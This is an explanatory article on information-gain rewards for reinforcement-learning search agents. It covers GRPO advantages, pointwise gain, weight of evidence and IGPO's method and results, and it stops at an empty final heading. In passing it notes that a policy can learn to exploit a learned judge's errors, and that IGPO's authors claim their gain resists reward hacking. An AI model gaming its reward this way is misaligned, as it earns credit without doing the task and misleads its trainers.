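# Information gain as a reward for search agents: how it is computed and how it fails

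## Why search agents are given rewards before the final answer

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine while it works on a question, read the results, and query again before it answers. Searching gives the model information that its training data lacks and lets it combine facts that no single document contains. Researchers commonly train search agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and the training update makes the more successful attempts more likely. Since 2025, some research groups have also rewarded individual searches. One family of these rewards, known as information gain, is computed from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the correct answer with and without the retrieved documents.

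### A question with two searches

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent asked who was the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The agent first reasons that it has to find out who the psychologist is. It searches for "father of modern experimental psychology" and gets a passage about Wilhelm Wundt that also mentions his parents. The agent notes Wundt's name and searches for "Wilhelm Wundt father". The second passage describes Wundt as the fourth child of Maximilian Wundt, a Lutheran minister, so the agent can answer.

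The language model being trained is the *policy*. A *trajectory* is one attempt at a question, from the first thought to the final answer. Each round of reasoning, query and returned documents is a *turn*. The attempt above has two turns, followed by an answer. The training data contain only the question and a *reference answer*, here "Maximilian Wundt", with no record of which queries were good.

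An *outcome reward* is a single number for the whole trajectory that measures how well the final answer matches the reference answer. Under exact match, the strictest version, the reward is 1 if the two match, ignoring details such as capitalization and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer measure, the word-level F1 score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. F1 can give partial credit to a wrong answer. An agent that stopped after the first search and answered "Wilhelm Wundt" would earn 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5 for naming the son, because one word matches.

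### The probability of an answer that the model did not write

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats. The program can also use these distributions to score an existing text, such as the reference answer. It places the answer after the question and the documents, then multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given all the text before it, to get the probability of the whole answer. This method is called teacher forcing. The model generates nothing, and it can score all the tokens in a single pass because they are already there.

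Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The whole answer has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Researchers normally add the natural logarithms instead, here −0.69, −0.22 and −0.11, which sum to −1.02. A product of many numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately, but a sum of logarithms does not. Wang and colleagues give this numerical stability as their reason for using logarithms. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%.

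Wang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both divide the sum of log-probabilities by the number of tokens, so that answers do not score lower just for being longer. In the Wundt example, the average log-probability per token was −2.07 after the first search and −0.41 after the second. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.13 and 0.66.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

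Many search agents learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy attempts the same question several times, and each trajectory competes with the others in its group. If r is the reward of one trajectory, its *advantage* is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

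The update raises the probability of the tokens the policy wrote in a trajectory if that trajectory's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The calculation excludes the retrieved documents because the policy did not write them. With five trajectories and a reward of 1 or 0, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct answers out of 5 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
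|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.49 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0 | none in the group |

When all five fail or all five succeed, each reward equals the mean, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question. Many versions of GRPO also include a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and this penalty still applies. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses the term "silent groups" for such cases.

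*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that advantages are larger when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because the standard deviation is small. A single correct answer gets an advantage of +2 in a group of five and would get +3.87 in a group of sixteen. Without that correct answer, the signal drops abruptly from its maximum to zero.

Groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers have a different weakness. GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so if an agent wastes its first search and finds the answer with its second, the update reinforces both queries equally. If the agent finds the right document and then misreads it, the update discourages the query that found the document. *TSPO* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counted how often this could matter. Of 51,713 trajectories from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct,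 an open model with about seven billion parameters, 41,621 ended in a wrong answer, and in 25,645 of those (62%) the reference answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text. These trajectories received a reward of zero, the same as trajectories that had found nothing. The count probably overstates the success of the searches somewhat, since a short answer such as a year can appear in an irrelevant passage.

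An outcome reward can also reinforce searches that did not contribute to the answer. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) checked 9,000 training questions against the copy of Wikipedia that most of these experiments use, and found that 3,321 depended on documents missing from it. A policy trained on the outcome reward alone still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. For 831 of those, every attempt was correct, so the advantages were zero. The other 866 had both correct and incorrect attempts, so GRPO reinforced the searches in the correct ones, although the answers may well have come from the model's memory. Ma and colleagues, however, found no correct answers when the reference answer was absent from the retrieved text. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a passage other than the annotated one can contain the answer, and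 the experiments used different models.

### How often every attempt fails

Liang and colleagues trained a model of about three billion parameters, with five trajectories per question. At the first step, all five trajectories scored an F1 of zero on about 58% of the questions. At step 200, the last, this still happened on 10%. These figures slightly overstate the share of questions that gave no training signal, because the reward also had a component for notes that contained the reference answer, so trajectories with equally wrong answers could still receive different rewards.

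One of their failed groups concerns the director of the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1994, with Robert Zemeckis as the reference answer. One trajectory searched for that year's winner and retrieved a passage which named *Forrest Gump* and Zemeckis, but after a further search it answered with the film's producer. Another searched for "best picture movies", learned little and answered Steven Spielberg. Both got an advantage of about zero. (The question is a poor one, as it happens: at the ceremony held in 1994 the award went to *Schindler's List*, which Spielberg did direct.)

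Other measurements did not fall as low as 10%. Ma and colleagues, who also sampled five trajectories per question but scored them by exact match, found that every answer was wrong in at least 40% of groups throughout training. Part of the difference may come from the metric, because exact match counts near misses as failures and F1 gives them partial credit. *InfoFlow* (Luo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used harder questions that need longer chains of searches, and reports that all four attempts failed on 76.7% of them before any training. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories reduced this to 46.0%.

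A simple calculation reproduces the dependence on difficulty. If an agent gets each step of a question right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, it completes two steps 49% of the time and four steps only 24% of the time. If each of G independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.1, this is 59% with five attempts and 19% with sixteen. Larger groups therefore help, but they take more computation because every attempt involves several rounds of text generation and retrieval. Wang and colleagues found that sampling the trajectories already took 82.6% of the time of a training step.

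A common remedy is to keep sampling and discard groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail, as *DAPO* (2025) proposed for mathematical reasoning. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that it takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average to get both a success and a failure on a question, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. That is 3 attempts for p = 0.5, about 10 for 0.1 and about 100 for 0.01. Discarding groups also doesn't fix the other weakness, that all searches in a trajectory get equal credit.

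### Other ways to judge the steps

The obvious alternative is to have people grade each step. For mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, made by people who had passed a screening test. Few groups can afford that for every new task. In search, researchers often use a stronger language model instead of annotators. Luo and colleagues used one to list the intermediate facts behind 18,000 questions, then gave agents partial rewards for finding those facts. This removes most of the labour, but the rewards now depend on the stronger model's approach to the question.

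Labels can also be used to train a reward model, which then judges new steps. This requires an additional model and labels to train it on, and its judgements are only as good as those labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model with 32 billion parameters to label the steps of search agents. The researchers checked 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with 84% of its labels. In a separate audit with a frontier model, agreement beyond chance (on a scale where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for answers but only 0.52 for searches, the steps that matter most here. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a policy can learn to exploit a learned judge's errors, a danger that rule-based checks of the final answer had largely removed.

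Repeated sampling needs no labels beyond the reference answer. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a model completes a solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. With five trajectories of three searches each and eight completions per search, a single question would require 120 additional attempts. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number of completions by using a binary search to find the first wrong step, but this suits mathematics better than search, where an agent can recover from a useless query. The scores are also noisy, partly because the model completing the solutions makes mistakes, as *SCAN* (2025) observes. If every completion fails, as can happen on the hardest questions, a good first search and a bad one both score zero, just as they would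 if only the final answer were rewarded.

Ma and colleagues use a method that needs much less computation. When the final answer is wrong, they give a partial reward to every turn up to the first one whose documents contain the reference answer. This requires only a text comparison, but useless searches before that point receive the same reward as useful ones.

Rewards for single steps do not always improve on the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues compared an outcome reward alone with three methods of step-level credit, one of them based on information gain. Under the same training conditions, the outcome reward had the highest average accuracy in three of five settings. Information gain is attractive because it needs only the reference answer and a model to score it. The reward for a search depends on how much the documents it returned raise the probability of that answer.

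## From mutual information to a score for one document

In statistics, "information gain" usually means an average over all possible results of an observation. A search agent's reward is instead computed for one set of retrieved documents and the one answer marked correct in the training data. Under one condition, the average of this reward equals the statistical quantity, but the reward for a single document can have the opposite sign.

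### Uncertainty before and after a search

Suppose an agent considers four answers possible and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out such a belief is. For an answer Y with probabilities p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If two log-probabilities differ by 1 nat, one probability is about 2.72 times the other. A belief that puts all its probability on one answer has an entropy of zero, one that spreads it equally over four answers has 1.39 nats, and the belief above has 1.28 nats.

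An agent has to choose its query before it knows what will come back, so a measure of the query's value must average over the possible documents. The statistician Dennis Lindley dealt with the same problem for scientific experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure what an experiment adds to prior knowledge, for cases where the aim is to learn about the world and not to reach a decision. The expected information gain is the entropy before the experiment minus the average entropy after it:

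EIG = H(Y) − Σ p(d) H(Y | d).

In a search, the query is the experiment and the returned document d is its result. The expected information gain is the *mutual information* between answer and document, I(Y; D). If the agent updates its belief correctly, this quantity is never negative, and it is zero only when the document is independent of the answer.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a single document moves the belief:

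D(after ‖ before) = Σ p(y | d) ln [p(y | d) / p(y)].

This divergence, averaged over documents, also equals the mutual information, a standard result that Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use in *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching*. For a single document, the fall in entropy and the divergence generally differ. In the table below, a search returns document A with probability 0.4 and document B with probability 0.6.

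| Document | Belief afterwards | Fall in entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.07, 0.47, 0.31, 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Document B changes which answer the agent considers most likely but leaves the agent almost as uncertain as before, so the divergence is much larger than the fall in entropy. Other documents can raise the entropy, whereas the divergence is never negative.

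### Becoming surer and moving towards the truth

Now let the search return document A, and let the third answer be the correct one. The agent is much surer than it was, but of the wrong answer. The *pointwise gain* looks only at the correct answer, y*:

g = ln p(y* | d) − ln p(y*).

The search lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.03, so the pointwise gain is ln 0.03 − ln 0.2, or about −1.90 nats. A reward for falling entropy would give the agent +0.85 for this search, while a reward based on the pointwise gain would give it −1.90.

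In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove that, for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, the expected fall in entropy is never negative and a more reliable source is worth at least as much as a less reliable one. But they note that entropy can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong, so they train on the change in the log-probability of the correct answer instead. Their theorems are about entropy, so they motivate this reward but don't strictly apply to it. The terminology can be confusing because Yu and colleagues use "pointwise information gain" for the fall in entropy after one document, which is +0.85 in the example.

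Knowing the answer also makes the gain easier to compute, because the pointwise gain requires only the probability of that one short text, with and without the document. Entropy requires the probabilities of all possible answers, which nobody can list for free text. Yu and colleagues call direct estimation of the expected gain intractable on the open web and use substitutes.

This makes the reward verifier-based. Like an outcome reward, it checks the model against a reference answer from outside, so the model cannot earn it merely by growing confident. It also inherits the limits of that answer: a training program can't compute it for a question whose answer nobody has recorded, and an error in the record becomes an error in the reward. The check is softer than exact match as well, because a language model supplies the probabilities. (Rewards based on entropy need no reference answer.)

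The agent can still answer incorrectly when the gain is positive. If a document raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1% to 1%, the gain is 2.3 nats, but the agent will still almost always be wrong. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several turns, reports the total gain for 3,972 trajectories. The mean was 4.06 for trajectories with correct answers and 2.10 for those with wrong answers in a valid format, so even the wrong trajectories made the right answer more probable on average. The difference may be partly because the correct trajectories had easier questions, as the paper notes.

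### When the average equals mutual information

In the example, document A gives a gain of +0.81 if the first answer is correct, −1.79 if the second is, −1.90 for the third and −1.61 for the fourth. If the belief after reading A is accurate, the first answer is correct 90% of the time, the second 5%, the third 3% and the fourth 2%. The average gain is then

0.90 × 0.81 − 0.05 × 1.79 − 0.03 × 1.90 − 0.02 × 1.61 = 0.55,

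which is the KL divergence for document A. Averaging over both documents gives 0.40, the mutual information. In general,

Σ p(y, d) ln [p(y | d) / p(y)] = Σ p(d) D(after ‖ before) = I(Y; D),

where the first sum runs over all combinations of correct answer and document. The condition is that the scoring model, the model whose probabilities enter the gain, has the correct probabilities both with and without the document. Correct means that they match how often each answer is right among questions and documents that look the same to the model. An inaccurate scoring model breaks the equality.

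So a negative gain doesn't by itself mean that the model has made a mistake. Document A points to an answer that is right only nine times out of ten, so it misleads even an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs one time in ten. Large losses should be rare, however. If the probabilities are correct, the ratio p(y*) / p(y* | d) averages at most 1, so a gain of −k nats or worse has probability at most e^(−k), which is about 5% for −3 nats. A scoring model that produces such losses more often than that has some of its probabilities wrong.

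The equality also holds only on average over many searches, while the training program scores one search at a time. The same query and document can earn +0.81 on one question and −1.90 on another that looks identical to the agent. So even with a perfect scoring model, the reward for one search is a noisy estimate of the query's value.

A reward based on mutual information depends on what the information is about. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards agents that talk to users, measures gain as how much a user's feedback changes the agent's next action. In expectation, this corresponds to the mutual information between the feedback and that action. One source of error is smaller here because the policy generates the action, so the action's probability given the feedback is exact. But feedback can change what an agent does next without bringing it closer to a correct answer, so *InfoPO* combines the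 gain with an outcome reward.

### The logarithmic score and the weight of evidence

The pointwise gain can also be interpreted, without averaging over documents, as the change in the agent's score under the logarithmic scoring rule. A scoring rule grades a forecaster by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the example, the agent's score was ln 0.2 = −1.61 before document A and ln 0.03 = −3.51 after it.

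The logarithmic rule is *proper*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. If the true probabilities are p, stating q instead lowers the expected score by D(p ‖ q). The rule also ignores how probability is distributed among the wrong answers. An agent with 3% on the correct answer gets the same score whether it has 90% on a single wrong answer or spreads the other 97% over a hundred of them, although in the second case one more document might easily settle which answer is correct.

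A search agent normally makes no explicit forecast, so the training program derives one from the token probabilities. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes an alternative for tasks in which a simulator can compute the exact belief. The agent writes out its estimate, and one version of the reward includes a grade for that estimate, based partly on a logarithmic score.

Statisticians have also measured evidence by *odds*, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false. I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, defined the *weight of evidence* as the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after the evidence to the odds before it. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good points out that the codebreakers used this quantity long before Shannon's work, and that calling it information is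 historically misleading. He also notes that the weight of evidence for a hypothesis is the pointwise gain for the hypothesis minus the pointwise gain for its negation.

In the four-answer example, the probability that the third answer is wrong rises from 0.80 to 0.97, a gain of 0.19 nats for the negation. The weight of evidence for the third answer is therefore −1.90 − 0.19 = −2.09. This is close to the gain of −1.90 for the answer itself because the answer was initially improbable. The two measures diverge when the initial probability is high.

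| Probability of the correct answer | Pointwise gain (nats) | Weight of evidence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 20% to 3% | −1.90 | −2.09 |
| 50% to 99% | 0.68 | 4.60 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.01 | 2.31 |

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good rejects the ratio of probabilities, and its logarithm, as a measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. His main example concerns the difference between probabilities. A rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 both add a quarter, but only the second brings certainty, and a hypothesis that starts at 0.9 cannot rise by a quarter. He then extends the objection to ratios. Doubling a probability of 1% gives only 2%, while doubling one of 50% gives certainty, yet both give a gain of 0.69 nats.

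One example from Liang and colleagues has this property. When they asked for the capital of France, the log-probability of "Paris" was −0.28 with random documents and −0.15 with the retrieved ones, a gain of 0.13. If "Paris" is a single token, its probability rose from about 76% to 86%, which doubles the odds and gives a weight of evidence of about 0.69.

Good's objection is sound for a juror or scientist who wants to know how strong the evidence is, but it has less force for a training reward. The last row of the table shows the problem with using odds, because the weight of evidence would give a reward of 2.31 nats for making an agent slightly surer of an answer it already had. The pointwise gain cannot exceed −ln p(y*), so it can give the largest rewards where the agent had the most to learn. This limit also makes the gain a poor measure of query quality, because an excellent query gets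 almost no reward if the model knew the answer before it searched.

### Dividing by the length of the answer

Dividing by the number of tokens in the answer makes the score an average gain per token. In a version of the Wundt question that needs only one search, Liang and colleagues found an average log-probability of −3.54 per token for "Maximilian Wundt" with random documents and −1.82 with the retrieved ones. This gain of 1.72 nats per token multiplies the typical token probability by 5.6. If the name has four tokens, the gain for the whole answer is 6.88 nats, which multiplies the probability of the name by about 970.

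Dividing by length gives equal changes in belief unequal rewards. When the probability of a whole answer doubles, a one-token answer gets a reward of 0.69 and a four-token answer gets 0.17. This matters most when a method applies a fixed threshold. Liang and colleagues set gains between −0.5 and 0.5 nats per token to zero. A one-token answer passes this threshold when its probability rises by a factor of 1.65, but a four-token answer needs a factor of 7.4. Long names also tend to contain tokens that are easy to predict once the first one is known, and these add nothing to the gain but still count toward the length.

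Each answer's contribution is now divided by its length, so questions with longer answers count less, and the average no longer equals the mutual information unless every answer is a single token long. If the scoring model is correct, the average still cannot be negative, because the gain for any given correct answer, averaged over the documents that accompany it, is at least zero.

The score also depends on the exact wording of the answer. "Einstein" and "Albert Einstein" are the same answer to a reader but have different probabilities, and a document that uses one form may lower the probability of the other. Liang and colleagues average over the accepted variants when the training data list several. Hu and colleagues sample answers from the model, group those that imply each other, and measure the gain for the whole group that matches the reference answer. This is closer to measuring the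 probability of the answer itself, however it is worded, but it requires the model to generate text and a second model to judge which answers are equivalent.

In a footnote, Liang and colleagues state that their quantity is a log-likelihood ratio evaluated at the correct answer, not a Shannon information gain. They keep the term for its intuitive reading, in which positive values mean more confidence in that answer. Their quantity also differs from the identity because it is divided by length and because its "before" term comes from random documents, whereas the identity needs the model's correct probability without any document. Another of their cases shows that a sensible query and a relevant passage can receive a negative score. A search for the year in which the Eiffel Tower was completed returned a passage that contains the right year, 1889, but also mentions 1887. The log-probability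 of the answer fell from −0.18 with random documents to −0.42 with the real one, a gain of −0.24.

### From training retrievers to training agents

Rewarding an agent for a rise in the log-score predates search agents built on language models. *Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (2016) rewards an agent for each question it asks about a partly hidden world. The reward is the log-probability that the agent's model gives to the true state of the world after the answer, minus the log-probability it gave before the question.

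Researchers later used the likelihood of the correct answer to train the *retriever*, the program that ranks documents by their relevance to a query. *Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) does this without labels for which documents are useful. In its method, called perplexity distillation, the retriever proposes several documents, and the language model computes the probability of the correct answer given each one. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives a target distribution over the documents. Training reduces the KL divergence between this target and the retriever's own distribution, so the retriever learns to prefer documents that make the correct answer likely.

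This target ranks documents by the likelihood of the answer, which is the same as ranking them by pointwise gain. The log-probability of the answer without any document is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it from each score changes neither the ranking nor the result of the division. Izacard and colleagues also tried removing one document from the set and measuring how much worse the prediction becomes, which takes more compute. They warn that for long outputs the scores may hardly differ between documents, and they add an adjustable parameter that can increase the differences. Their system answered 42.4% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark correctly after training on 64 examples, almost three points more than a model with about fifty times as many parameters. That result reflects the whole design, including extensive joint pre-training, not just the retriever's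 training signal.

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, applied the idea to language models that they could query but not modify. They split 256-token passages in half, used the first half as the query, and had GPT-3 Curie score how well each of 20 retrieved documents helped to predict the second half. They used these scores to train only the retriever. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, adding documents from the untrained retriever improved text prediction by 4.7% on average, and the trained retriever raised this to 7.7%. A retriever trained on one model's likelihoods thus helped other models too. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the benefit was much smaller. Retrieval raised Codex's accuracy from 68.3% to 71.4%, and training the retriever added only another 0.4 points. *ATLANTIC* (2023) used perplexity distillation to train a retriever of scientific documents.

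In search agents such as those of Wang and colleagues, training shifts from the retriever to the policy that writes the queries. The policy learns by reinforcement learning because a search engine returns documents but no gradient for improving the query. Later methods use the score in other ways. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide which unfinished trajectories to extend. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards increases in the belief in the correct concept but sets decreases to zero, so document A in the example would bring no penalty. Before training on this reward, the researchers tested whether larger belief changes help. They sampled several options, kept the one that raised the belief most, and found that success improved at every model size. This procedure is useful only as a diagnostic, because choosing an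 option requires the correct answer.

When the learner is a search agent instead of a retriever, the probability of the answer without the document also no longer cancels as it does in Atlas. A retriever compares documents for one query in one context, so this probability is the same for every document. A search agent reaches its second or third query by different routes, with different documents already in its context. The probability of the answer before the new document therefore differs between trajectories, and the reward depends on what the training program subtracts.

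## Rewarding each turn by the change in the answer's probability

Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, calculates each turn's reward as the reference answer's score after that turn minus its score after the previous turn. A search is therefore rewarded only for what it added to the text already in the agent's context. Several later methods keep this difference but change the scoring model, the normalization or the kind of training.

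### From gains to an update

After each search, the program measures how probable the reference answer would be if the agent stopped there. To do this, it inserts a stock thought, "Now there's enough information to answer", and then the reference answer between the tags that normally enclose a final answer. The format matches that of a real answer because the model would probably assign a low probability to a bare name straight after a search result, however well the documents supported it.

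The policy is its own scoring model. Let ℓ(t) be the average log-probability per token of the reference answer after turn t, and ℓ(0) its value when the policy has seen only the question. The gain of turn t is

g(t) = ℓ(t) − ℓ(t − 1).

The last turn, in which the agent answers, receives the outcome reward instead of a gain. This reward is the F1 score, or a penalty if the output breaks the required format. The program treats the gains as fixed numbers during the update, so training reinforces the thoughts and queries that preceded a high gain but does not directly raise the probability of the reference answer.

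Next, the program normalizes the gains from all trajectories for the same question by their mean and standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards. It normalizes the outcome rewards separately. The advantage of a turn is its own normalized gain plus everything that follows:

A(t) = ĝ(t) + γ ĝ(t + 1) + γ² ĝ(t + 2) + … + γ^(T − t) R̂,

where T is the answer turn, R̂ is the normalized outcome reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues set γ to 1, so later rewards count in full. (Without normalization, the gains would then add up to the last ℓ minus the ℓ before turn t, because the values in between cancel.) Every token that the policy wrote in a turn gets that turn's advantage, and the rest of the update is the same as in GRPO.

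One of their examples asks for the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp, a German noblewoman. The agent first searches for Augusta Marie and finds her own dates, with a gain of −0.39. It then searches for her parents and finds her mother's name, and finally searches for the mother and finds the correct date, 22 November 1610. The table shows the advantages if the group's gains have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and its outcome rewards have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.49. These group statistics are invented for illustration.

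| Turn | Reward | Normalized reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Augusta Marie | −0.39 | −0.98 | 2.30 |
| Search for her parents | 0.45 | 0.70 | 3.28 |
| Search for her mother | 0.78 | 1.36 | 2.58 |
| Final answer | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

Wang and colleagues describe the negative gain as a penalty for the failed first search, but it only lowers that search's advantage to 2.30, from the 3.28 it would have had with an average gain. The advantage is still positive, so the update makes the search more likely.

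In another example, the agent must decide whether *College Lovers* or *The Dixie Flyer* had the younger director. It finds the directors' birth years, which gives a gain of 0.42, but then concludes that the man born earlier is the younger one. With the same assumed gain statistics, the search has a normalized gain of 0.64. If every attempt in the group failed, the outcome term is zero and the update reinforces this useful search, whereas GRPO would provide no learning signal. If some attempts succeeded and the outcome rewards are as in the table, the wrong answer contributes −0.82. The search's total is then −0.18, so the update mildly discourages it. IGPO gives informative searches more credit than GRPO does, but a later mistake can still reduce that credit.

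### Scoring all turns in one pass

Scoring the answer after every turn could require a separate run of the model for each turn. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using a step already in GRPO training, which recomputes the probabilities of all tokens in a finished trajectory. They extend the model's attention mask, a table that determines which other tokens each token can draw on, so that the model can score the reference answer after each turn in the same pass, using only the text up to that turn.

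For a trajectory of s tokens and an answer of g tokens, they calculate that the extra computation is less than 2g/s of the pass. With about ten answer tokens and ten thousand trajectory tokens, that is roughly 0.2%. The pass takes 4.8% of the time of a training step, so the extra computation takes about one ten-thousandth of the step's time. They seem to have counted the answer only once and left out the stock thought. Nine wrapped copies might come to 200 tokens, which would raise the extra time to about 0.2% of the step, still negligible beside the time spent sampling trajectories.

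### Results on seven question sets

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). The agents searched the live web with Google and had up to ten turns per question. Each training step covered 32 questions, with 16 trajectories per question. They tested the agents on seven question sets, four in-domain and three out-of-domain (PopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle). The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The first three sets in the table contain mostly questions that need one fact, and the other four contain questions that need several facts (multi-hop questions).

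| Question set | GRPO, 3B | IGPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | IGPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 31.0 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 46.4 |
| TriviaQA | 55.6 | 69.2 | 77.0 | 80.6 |
| PopQA | 34.9 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 53.8 |
| HotpotQA | 27.5 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 59.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 29.4 | 51.4 | 57.7 | 72.1 |
| MuSiQue | 12.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 32.7 |
| Bamboogle | 35.7 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 77.0 |
| Average | 32.3 | 48.9 | 51.9 | 60.2 |

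The average improvement is 16.6 points for the smaller model and 8.3 for the larger 7B model, which gains about 11 points on multi-hop questions and under 5 on the others. This fits the method's purpose, because weaker models and longer questions produce more groups in which every attempt fails. IGPO scored below GRPO on only 3.6% of test questions. Wang and colleagues attribute most of these losses to ambiguous training questions, such as who wrote *Childhood*.

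Wang and colleagues trained GRPO and four other reinforcement-learning algorithms themselves, with the same settings, and the best of these, GSPO, averaged 52.0. They copied the published results for the specialized search agents, including Search-R1, R1-Searcher, DeepResearcher, StepSearch, ReasoningRAG and GiGPO, as well as methods that only prompt a model. Differences in search tools and training can affect such comparisons. Search-R1, for example, used a local search engine. The copied result for DeepResearcher, which learns from an outcome reward and whose settings Wang and colleagues adopted, is 53.9, two points better than their own GRPO run. A stronger baseline might therefore have reduced the 7B advantage to about six points.

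Two other groups have run IGPO as a baseline for their own methods and found much smaller differences. In *A²TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with a local search engine and scored the answers by exact match. On multi-hop questions, IGPO was 1.1 points worse than GRPO for one model and 0.2 to 0.3 points better for the other two. On single-hop questions, it was better by less than 0.3 points for all three. In *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents that search with images as well as text. IGPO beat GRPO by 1.0 point for a 2B model and 1.1 points for a 4B model.

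Chen and colleagues describe an earlier form of IGPO, which uses plain probabilities and normalizes gains and outcome rewards together. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because the earlier form still beat GRPO by 6.8 points in Wang and colleagues' tests. The search environment and the state of the model before reinforcement learning may matter more. Li and colleagues had first fine-tuned their models on 10,000 search trajectories, which probably left fewer groups of attempts without a single success. Each research team also had a reason to tune its own method more carefully than the competing ones. The 8-point advantage has therefore appeared in only one setup, and little of it has so far been reproduced in others. Xie (2026), in *TIPS*, tests a related reward based on turn-level information and reports an 11.8% relative improvement in exact match over PPO, an older reinforcement-learning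 algorithm.

### What each part of the reward contributes

When Wang and colleagues trained on the gain alone, average F1 was 53.5 for the 7B model and 34.6 for the 3B model. Training on the outcome reward alone gave 51.9 and 32.3. Training on both rewards gave 60.2 and 48.9, which for the 3B model is more than 14 points higher than the gain alone.

The results for the earlier form of IGPO suggest why. At both sizes, the gain alone did better than the outcome reward on all four multi-hop sets and worse on all three single-hop sets. The gain covers only the turns before the answer, so it trains the policy to find evidence but not to write the final answer correctly. On questions that need only one search, much of the remaining error may come from the answer turn. Better searches also produce more correct answers for the outcome reward to reinforce. Wang and colleagues also infer that the gain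 resists reward hacking, because training on it alone was stable, but average accuracy tests this only indirectly.

They also compared ways of computing and normalizing the gain.

| Gain | Normalization | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | Gains and outcomes together | 47.6 | 58.7 |
| Change in probability | Separate | 48.0 | 59.4 |
| Change in log-probability | Separate | 48.9 | 60.2 |

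With plain probabilities, a rise from 0.1% to 1% earns about as much reward as one from 50% to 51%. With log-probabilities, the first rise earns over a hundred times as much as the second. Log-probabilities therefore give more weight to early progress on hard questions, where the answer is still improbable. They also make the gains much larger than F1 scores, which is why Wang and colleagues did not test them with joint normalization. Both changes helped at both sizes, but each added less than a point, which could be due to chance variation between training runs.

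### The bound on accumulated error

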